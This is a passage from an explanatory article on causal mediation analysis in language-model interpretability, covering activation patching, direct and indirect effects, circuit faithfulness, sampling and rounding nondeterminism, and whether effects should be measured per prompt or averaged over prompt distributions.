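# Single-prompt effects and averages over prompts in the causal mediation analysis of neural networks

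## Units, potential outcomes and effects carried by a component

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Medical researchers and social scientists use it on people. For example, a drug may act on a disease both directly and through a habit that it changes. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have recently applied it to language models, where the cause is a change in the text that the model receives (the prompt), the outcome is a change in the words it predicts next, and the mediator is an internal part of the network. Anyone with a copy of a network can rerun it on the same prompt under any intervention, whereas a doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Researchers can therefore compute effects for single prompts,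 but they disagree about whether to report those, an average over many prompts, or averages within groups of similar prompts. Most of the relevant experiments use small open models, from GPT-2 up to Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion parameters.

### One unit, two potential outcomes

The basic vocabulary comes from a statistical model that Holland (1986) set out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credited to Donald Rubin. The model starts from a population of units, the individual things on which a cause can act, such as people, plots of land or pieces of laboratory equipment. Each unit u could receive a treatment t or a control c, so it has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) under the treatment and Y_c(u) under the control. The unit-level effect is the difference between them, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). An effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative. For example, a drug's effect is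 defined by comparison with a placebo, no treatment or surgery.

The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years on the standard treatment and one more year after a new operation. The effect of the operation on Joyce is therefore minus three years. Her doctors can never observe this effect, because if she gets the standard treatment, they don't learn how long she would have lived after the operation.

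Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on it. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the usual one, and whose score after the other programme cannot be observed. Holland argued that even when we flick a light switch and see the lamp come on, we infer an effect only by assuming that the lamp would otherwise have stayed off. If the lamp had been flickering by itself for the past hour, we would trust the experiment much less.

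He described two solutions to the problem. The scientific solution is to assume that occasions, or units, are interchangeable. An engineer can apply the control to a device, measure the response, then apply the treatment and measure again. The difference is the effect if the response to the control does not depend on when she applies it (temporal stability) and the first trial does not alter the second (causal transience). Or she can prepare two specimens so carefully that they would respond alike, and treat only one (unit homogeneity). No experiment can prove these assumptions, though careful work can make them plausible.

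The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and asks for the average effect over the population:

T = E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

The right-hand side is useful because each of its terms involves only one of the two potential outcomes, so different units can supply them. Some people take the drug, others do not, and the researcher subtracts one group's mean from the other's. But if doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients, the mean among the treated would not be the mean that the whole population would have had under treatment. Assigning patients at random makes exposure independent of the potential outcomes, so the difference between the two group means estimates T.

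The average effect T equals every unit's effect only if the effect is the same for all units, an assumption that Holland called constant effect. Researchers can check this in part by splitting the population and comparing the average effects in each part. A difference refutes the assumption, but equal averages do not prove it. Holland wrote that when effects vary widely and the interest is in one particular unit, the average may be "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". Many statisticians were nevertheless content with averages. Jerzy Neyman, who had defined individual effects in 1923, wrote twelve years later that if the treatments had the same average yield, the question of whether they acted differently on separate plots seemed "uninteresting and academic".

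### Direct and indirect effects

A unit-level effect includes everything the cause does, by every route. To separate the routes, Pearl (2013; first published in 2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considered a drug that can cause headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The problem is to determine how much of the drug's benefit comes through the aspirin.

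Pearl's answer for a single patient uses two mixed situations that would not arise on their own. In the first, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as she would have taken without it, and the resulting change in her outcome is the direct effect. In the second, she goes without the drug but takes the aspirin she would have taken with it, and the resulting change is the indirect effect. Pearl called these effects natural because the mediator, aspirin, takes a value that this patient would have reached rather than a dose that the experimenter sets for everyone.

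In symbols, let x be the base input and x′ the counterfactual input that we compare it with. M(x) is the value the mediator takes on x. Y(x, M(x′)) is the outcome when the input is x but the mediator has the value it would take on x′, so an undisturbed case is Y(x, M(x)). For one unit:

- Total effect: TE = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

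The corresponding average effects are the means of these quantities over a population of units.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin if and only if she takes a drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, her natural indirect effect is zero too, even though taking the drug cures her. The total effect of going from x to x′ does always equal the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x′ to x.

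These definitions are hard to apply to patients, because Y(x, M(x′)) depends on how much aspirin an untreated person would have taken if treated. With a language model, we can find the corresponding value by running the program once more.

### Patching a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A transformer, the standard design, carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, and later parts take their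 input from that sum. The output of any part can therefore reach every later part, and researchers treat each such link as an edge in a graph. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats this graph as a causal graph in which the input is the cause, the output is the effect, and anything in between can mediate between them. A mediator can be a single neuron (one number in one of the vectors), an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction in the space of vectors that does not align with any single neuron.

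The technique that measures the effect of such a part is activation patching, which also goes by the names interchange intervention and causal tracing. For the natural indirect effect it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt x′ and store the value of the chosen component.
2. Run the model on the base prompt x and record the output.
3. Run the model on x again, but overwrite the component with the stored value and let everything after it recompute. This is the patched run.

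The natural indirect effect for this pair of prompts is the output of the third run minus the output of the second. The unit is the pair, because changing either prompt changes the comparison.

Many papers patch in the opposite direction. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, restore one component to its value from the clean run, and check whether the answer "Paris" comes back. This patched run is Y(x′, M(x)). Zhang and Nanda compare it with the corrupted run, whereas the natural direct effect is the difference between it and the clean run.

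The result of a patching experiment can depend on the direction of the patch. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call copying corrupted values into a clean run noising, and the reverse denoising. They imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising only one restores nothing. If either is enough, noising only one does nothing because the other is still intact, and denoising one restores the behaviour. Pearl's aspirin patient is a case of the first kind, with the drug and the aspirin as A and B. So a small indirect effect does not prove that a component plays no role, even for a single prompt with no sampling error.

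### The nurse example

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They divide the model's probability of "he" as the next word by its probability of "she". For one prompt, "The nurse said that", the probabilities are about 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they change "nurse" to "man", the probabilities become about 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1.

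Vig and colleagues express effects as proportional changes, so they divide where Pearl subtracts. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (The percentages themselves, without the rounding to 0.14, would give almost 94, which shows how much a small denominator matters. How to average such ratios over many prompts is a problem for later.)

Two more runs give the direct and indirect effects of one neuron. For the indirect effect, the model runs on "The nurse said that", with the neuron at the position of "nurse" set to the value it has at "man" in the other sentence. The effect is the new he/she ratio divided by 0.14, minus 1. If the new ratio were 0.28, for example, the indirect effect would be 1, meaning that changing this neuron alone had doubled the ratio. For the direct effect, the model runs on "The man said that" with the neuron held at its "nurse" value, and the calculation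 is the same. This gives the effect of changing the word while that one neuron is held fixed.

Vig and colleagues did this for 17 sentence templates, which they filled with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. In a second set of sentences, about which person a pronoun refers to, they patched attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144. They also found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in a model that is far from linear. The definitions don't guarantee this for other models or tasks.

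### Logit difference and the indirect object task

Most later work measures the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so switching from "nurse" to "man" raises the logit difference between "he" and "she" by about 4.6. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because a component that raises both logits equally doesn't change it, and because contributions from different components roughly add up. With probability, adding 2 to a logit can produce an increase of 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that damages the model, and so flattens its predictions, can change the logit difference in the same way as a patch that restores the right answer.

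Researchers have tried these tools most often on indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

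Each template comes in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. The sentence above is ABBA because it names Mary, John, John and then, as the answer, Mary. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA, and its correct answer is also Mary. The order may well affect how the network finds the answer, because Wang and colleagues found heads that pass on the position of the first "John" as well as the name, and the position had the larger influence on the answer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) puts the two orders in separate datasets, since the swap puts different words at the same place in the sentence. The IOI dataset in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) is split equally between the two orders, with 15 wordings of each.

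An IOI sentence still needs a counterfactual prompt, and researchers choose different ones. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Zhang and Nanda change it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The second change should produce roughly twice the total effect of the first on the same base prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) remark that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, so *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, which includes IOI, fixes one set of counterfactual prompts for all entrants.

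### Circuits, faithfulness and overlap

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections (edges) that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues, working largely by hand, traced a circuit for IOI with 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output. Automatic methods score every edge by the effect of patching it, or by a faster approximation of that effect. They then keep the edges with the largest scores, usually after averaging over many prompts.

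Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when researchers patch or ablate (replace with zero or an average) everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues compute it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the full model's score on the base prompts, b′ is its score on the counterfactual prompts, and m is the score on the base prompts when every edge outside the circuit carries its counterfactual value. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on the base prompts and 0 on the counterfactual ones, a circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's score, and 0 means that it recovers nothing. The value can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

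Papers compute this measure either over a whole set of prompts or for one prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over prompts before comparing their circuit with the full model. The circuit's mean was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define the ratio for a single pair of prompts, so each pair has its own score.

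Wu and colleagues compare two circuits by their edge overlap, or Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share half their edges score only 0.33. Overlap is also not a substitute for measuring faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared two automatic methods whose circuits both shared most of their components with reference circuits, but on several tasks one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour clearly better.

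## What rerunning a network settles and what it leaves open

Vig and colleagues wrote that their method "does not suffer from" Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, because they could produce the model's output under any intervention on the same sentence. This is right for the effects they computed. A trained network's weights stay the same between runs, and one run does not affect the next. Temporal stability and causal transience, which Holland's engineer had to assume, therefore hold by construction, apart from some rounding errors.

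*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the causal analysis of neural networks as almost the reverse of ordinary causal analysis. Researchers know every parameter of the causal model, can intervene as often as they like and can read all the variables at once. But the model has an enormous number of parameters, hardly any of which have an obvious meaning.

### The four outcomes

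Pearl's definitions use four outcomes for each unit. In the table, x means not taking the drug (or running the base prompt), and x′ means taking it (or running the counterfactual prompt).

| Outcome | Input | Mediator's value | One patient | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x, M(x)) | x | from x | Observable if she goes without the drug | Ordinary run on x |
| Y(x′, M(x′)) | x′ | from x′ | Observable if she takes the drug | Ordinary run on x′ |
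| Y(x, M(x′)) | x | from x′ | Not observable | Patched run on x |
| Y(x′, M(x)) | x′ | from x | Not observable | Patched run on x′ |

We can observe only one of the first two outcomes for a patient, but we can measure all four for a network by rerunning it, so we can calculate the total, direct and indirect effects for a single prompt by subtraction.

If a doctor happened to give an untreated patient the dose of aspirin she would have taken on the drug, the result would be the mixed outcome Y(x, M(x′)), but nobody could tell that it was. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) lists this link between a fixed dose and the mixed outcome as a separate consistency assumption, because it relates potential quantities to each other and not to anything observed.

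### Assumptions across worlds

Randomising the drug gives medical researchers the average of each of the first two outcomes, but no group of patients ever shows a mixed one. They have to assemble its average from two groups, using what Pearl called the mediation formula:

E[Y(x′, M(x))] = Σ_m E[Y | x′, m] · P(m | x)

Here m is a dose of aspirin. The formula takes the mean outcome at each aspirin dose among people who took the drug and weights it by how common that dose is among people who did not.

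The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives four assumptions behind the formula. Three rule out common causes of the drug, the aspirin and the outcome, and an experimenter could satisfy them by randomising both the drug and the aspirin. The fourth, cross-world independence, requires that the aspirin dose a patient would take without the drug carry no information about how she would fare on the drug at any given aspirin dose. No physical experiment can ensure this, because it relates how the same person would respond in two mutually exclusive situations.

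Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how this assumption could fail unnoticed. Suppose we want to know how much of the benefit of knee replacement comes from faster walking. They imagine a gene that slows walking in people who keep their own knee but cannot affect an artificial one. In people who have the operation, the gene causes scarring, which lowers their quality of life. The gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life under the same treatment, so the ordinary assumptions hold. But the patients who would walk slowly without surgery are also the ones who would scar after it, so the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

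Suppose, for example, that without surgery half of the patients would walk at normal speed and half would report a good quality of life. After surgery, 60% would report a good quality of life if they walked slowly and 80% if they walked normally. The formula then gives 70% for the mixed outcome (surgery, with the walking speed each patient would have had without it), so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Without the cross-world assumption, Andrews and Didelez's bounds allow the mixed outcome to be anything from 40% to 100%. The direct effect could then be anywhere from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 50, and a larger sample would not narrow the range.

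Robins and Greenland recognised the difficulty in 1992. According to Andrews and Didelez, Robins and Greenland argued that checking the assumption would require a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which researchers observe a person with the treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person without it. In 2001, Pearl derived the average effects from a stricter causal model, which assumes that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent of one another and so implies cross-world independence.

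Rerunning a network is a crossover trial without carryover. Every prompt receives every treatment, so the researcher doesn't need to randomise. The researcher computes M(x) for a prompt and then Y(x′, M(x)) for the same prompt, so the result already includes any connection between the two, and no formula is needed to combine different groups.

### The joint distribution of effects

Rerunning a network also shows each unit's potential outcomes together, which a trial cannot do. Suppose that 50% of patients recover without a drug and 60% recover with it, an average gain of 10 percentage points. The drug might help 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it might help 50% and harm 40%, who would have recovered without it. Both cases, and everything in between, produce the same trial results. More generally, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification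 and Estimation* that even complete observational and experimental data leave open some questions about the joint distribution of potential outcomes.

With a network, we can count the prompts on which an intervention has a given effect. If patching an attention head lowers the logit of the right answer on 700 of 1,000 prompts and raises it on 300, we know those shares exactly and don't need to bound them. We can also compare different interventions on the same prompt. McGrath and colleagues did this for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, and reported how often one measure of a layer's importance exceeded another. Such counts are exact for the prompts in the experiment but only estimates for other prompts.

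### Choices inside a single effect

Even an exact effect depends on what is compared and on the scale used to measure it. When Vig and colleagues changed professions to "man" or "woman" and measured the ratio of the two pronouns, the average total effects in four versions of GPT-2 were between 97 and 131. When they changed the professions to "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects were between 7.5 and 12.5. The largest of the four models had the smallest effect in the first experiment and the largest in the second.

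The choice of scale can reverse which of two prompts shows the larger effect. Suppose an intervention raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.01 to 0.1 on one prompt and from 0.5 to 2 on another. As proportional changes, the effects are 9 and 3, so the first prompt seems more sensitive. But the share of "he" among the two pronouns rises by only 8 percentage points on the first prompt (from 1% to 9%), against 33 points on the second (from 33% to 67%). Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with measures of this second kind and found that their overall results held, but that doesn't settle which of two particular prompts has the larger effect.

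Researchers also have to choose what counts as a unit. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output on each prompt with its output on each of 15 other prompts, and the effect varied substantially between replacements. Each base prompt has 15 effects if the unit is a pair of prompts, but only one, an average over the 15 counterfactual prompts, if the unit is the base prompt alone. Two researchers could therefore both report "the effect on this prompt" and mean different quantities. The effect also depends on how the mediator is defined, including its token position. Vig and colleagues patched each neuron only at the word for the profession, and the same neuron at the word "said" would be another mediator with its own effect.

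A large model has too many edges to patch one at a time, so many studies skip the patched runs and estimate the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a component's value by the slope of the output with respect to that value at the base run. This approximation reintroduces estimation error, and the measured size of that error bears on the case for averaging.

### Sampled text

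A network computes its logits by fixed arithmetic. But when a model generates a longer text, a separate routine called the sampler picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for the next. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different texts even without an intervention. If a patched run produces a third text, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the patch.

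Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue, it might write "Thanks for asking". But it might also write that if it continued again from "blue", so the new colour need not have caused the new ending. To find out what the model would have written if it had chosen purple, we have to replace the word and also use the same random numbers for each later token as in the first run. In the illustration, the model then adds that purple is the colour of lavender. Reusing the random seed isn't enough, because the second run starts partway through the answer and the random numbers would go to the wrong tokens.

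Their solution is to write the sampler as a formula with the randomness as an explicit input. The Gumbel-max method draws a random number U for every token in the vocabulary from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest sum:

next token = the t that maximises logit(t) + U(t)

This gives every token exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Once we know the U values, nothing random is left. The unit is now the prompt together with its noise, and a counterfactual text is the text generated when the logits change but the noise stays fixed. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step so that they can reproduce the noise.

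In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) give a method for texts whose sampling noise was not saved. They sample noise values that would have produced the text and use them to run the altered model. Many sets of values could have produced the same text, so each text has a distribution of counterfactual versions. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and regenerated 75 sentences that had mentioned Paris. About 45% of the new versions still named Paris, while others changed more than the city. In one, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Because the noise is held fixed, the edit caused these changes, either directly or by changing earlier words that affected later ones.

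Fixing the noise does not make the answer unique, because different samplers can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose a model assigns 20% to "red", 40% to "blue" and 40% to "green". A common sampling method lays these shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number. A draw of 0.55 gives "blue", which runs from 0.20 to 0.60. If an intervention changes the shares to 2%, 50% and 48%, the stretch for "blue" ends at 0.52, so the same draw gives "green", even though "blue" has become more likely. The Gumbel-max sampler would have kept "blue", because it never switches to a token whose probability has grown by a smaller factor. No experiment on the model's probabilities can show which answer is right, since both samplers reproduce them exactly. The model's developer can look up which sampler produced a text, but otherwise the choice is a convention.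 *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that the model actually produced, which biases the result toward the original wording.

Researchers who patch a model and read the logits for a single next token avoid this problem because they don't sample any tokens. The problem matters for longer outputs, such as a chain of reasoning or an agent's actions.

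### Rounding errors

Even without sampling, two runs on the same prompt can give slightly different numbers, because computers round the result of each addition and the total therefore depends on the order of the additions. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

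The cause was the number of requests the server handled together. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on other users' requests. Repeating the same calculation in the same batch gives identical results. After He rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

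Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In the 16-bit format that most people use, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtains results identical to the last bit on different types of processor.

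In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.8% and 43.9% in one configuration and practically equal in another, a shift of about 0.12 in the logit difference. An error of this size would hardly change the total effect measured by patching GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the average logit difference is 3.56. But it could exceed the effect of a single edge, since the network has more than 32,000 edges and most contribute very little. A researcher can avoid the problem by computing the base run and the patched run with 32-bit arithmetic, on the same machine and in batches of the same size.

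### States that no prompt produces

A patched run mixes values from two prompts, and the network may never reach that combination by itself. Only the mediator's own value is natural in Pearl's sense.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use geometry to show that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the values of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's from the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from zero. Grant and colleagues prove that if we patch enough pairs, some patched states must fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes. They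 also found that patched states diverged from natural ones in all three of the popular intervention methods they tested.

Often this does no harm. If the direction in which a state is unusual has no effect on later layers, the output is the same as it would have been without the divergence. But the unusual state can also switch on a part of the network that no real input activates. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns class A when its score is above zero, where the score is the sum of three units that each output zero unless their input is positive. The third unit's input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, where the four numbers describe the state of the layer below. This is zero or negative on every natural state, so the unit is always off. They then add the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a state from class B, (0, 0, 1, 0). The sum is (0.5,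 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the third unit's input 0.5. The score rises from 0 to 0.5 and the network assigns class A, as the researcher expected, but the entire change came through a unit that plays no part in the network's normal decisions.

This effect measures exactly what the patch does, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. The same paper describes patches that look harmless in one context and change the output in another, and recommends that researchers report how far their patched states diverge and test them in several contexts. Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control a model's output may not care which mechanism inside the model produces the change.

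### Small effects from components at work

Even with a realistic patched state and exact arithmetic, a component that helps produce the output can have an effect close to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda give the case of two components that are each enough to produce the output alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither mattered. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

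Both cases have counterparts in networks. The table below has two components, A and B, that support the right answer on some prompt. It shows the logit difference after we patch one or both of them with their values from a counterfactual prompt on which neither supports that answer.

| Patched | Overdetermination | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A only | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| B only | 3.8 | 4.0 |
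| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the overdetermination column, A and B both feed a later component that is close to its maximum when either is active. Patching either one alone has an indirect effect of −0.2, while patching both has an effect of −4, so the separate effects add up to only a tenth of the total. In the self-repair column, A produces all 4 points of the logit difference in the undisturbed run and B contributes nothing. When we patch A, B becomes active and restores 70% of the loss, so A's indirect effect is only −1.2. B's indirect effect is zero, so a search that patches one component at a time would never find it.

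McGrath and colleagues calculated how much each attention layer's output added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the output. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The fall was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. When one attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

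Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads of this kind in GPT-2 small. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

There is less evidence for overdetermination than for self-repair. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured. Vig and colleagues' gender experiments are consistent with this. When they patched all the attention heads together, the effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by at most 11%. They tested GPT-2 models on one type of sentence, so the result does not rule out redundancy elsewhere.

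Patching in the other direction (denoising) catches some of these cases. In the overdetermination column, restoring A alone raises the logit difference from 0 to 3.8. The same test reveals A in the self-repair column but not B, which shows up only after we have removed A. To be sure of finding every such group, a researcher would have to test all combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Mueller suggests compromises such as a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the component that most increases the joint effect.

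A component can also affect another component without having much effect on the output. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her and ducks. Ducking saves her life, but she would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Pythia-70M, a small language model, provides a similar case. An earlier study of how the model continues numbered lists had found an internal feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final prediction and found a chain of earlier features, some detecting particular numbers, others lists of numbers, and others increasing sequences.

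## The view that effects should be averaged over a prompt distribution

How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object is a question about a task that includes many thousands of sentences. Measuring the exact effect for one sentence about Mary and John answers a much narrower question. Many researchers therefore hold that a claim about a task should name the prompts it covers and report the mean effect over them.

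### Why researchers average

Holland thought the average effect can be worth knowing for its own sake. He gave the example of a state education director who wants to know which reading programme would be best for all the state's first-graders. The director has to choose one programme for everybody, and the benefit of a good choice will appear in the statewide average score.

When developers delete an attention head or edit its weights, the change applies to every prompt the network receives afterwards. Suppose deleting a head raises the probability of the right answer by 10 percentage points on 90% of prompts and lowers it by 30 points on the rest. A developer who tested a single prompt would see only the gain or only the loss. The average effect, a gain of 6 points, is the overall result of the change.

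Averaging can also remove the effects of incidental wording. Suppose that patching some component makes the network favour "Mary" over "John" less, whichever of them is the indirect object. The component then seems to help with the task on a sentence where Mary is the right answer, and to hinder it when the two names are swapped. Over a set of prompts that contains both versions equally often, the effects cancel, as they should for a component that has nothing to do with finding indirect objects.

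According to Wu and colleagues, early circuit research often probed a single sample, which revealed little about how a model handles a task as a whole, so researchers moved to averages over many samples. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, had already argued for averaging when measuring the effect of a network's inputs. They applied a popular method, which divides the change in a function's output between its inputs, to y = ab. When a rises from 2 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, the method attributes about 3.5 of the change in y to a. If b rises to 100 instead, it attributes about 51 to the same change in a. Chattopadhyay and colleagues called this misleading and proposed averaging over the other inputs. But the effect of changing a in a product depends on b, so both figures are reasonable for their own case. Averaging gives a single figure that depends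 on the range of b the researcher chooses.

### From scores to a circuit

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, turned this view into an explicit statistical model. They start with a score S(e, x, x′) for each edge e, which measures its effect on one pair of base prompt x and counterfactual prompt x′. The target is the expected score over a joint distribution P of such pairs:

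S(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from P

Researchers cannot run every pair in P, so they estimate the target by the mean over a sample of n pairs:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

A selection rule then turns the estimated scores into a circuit. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and add more, up to 2,000, until the selected edges connect the input to the output. On this view, a published circuit is an estimate, and another sample of prompts might have produced a different one.

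The experiments used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Besides IOI, the tasks were subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and Greater-Than, where a prompt such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" should continue with a number above 42.

They computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than by intervening on each edge. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they scored the same edges by attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation, the approximation added enough noise that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

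Small errors in the scores can change which edges the selection rule includes in the circuit. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.11, and there is room for only one of them. If their scores vary independently across prompts, with standard deviations of half the mean, the weaker edge will be selected in about one in eleven samples of 100 prompts. If the standard deviations equal the means, it will be selected in about one in four. A circuit has many edges near the cut-off, so some of the selected edges are likely to differ from sample to sample.

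Méloux and colleagues measured these changes by altering the prompts in three ways and comparing the resulting circuits. In bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average edge overlap between circuits. It also gives the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

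| Change to the prompts | Overlap, as published | Overlap, like for like | Circuit error, as published | Circuit error, like for like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

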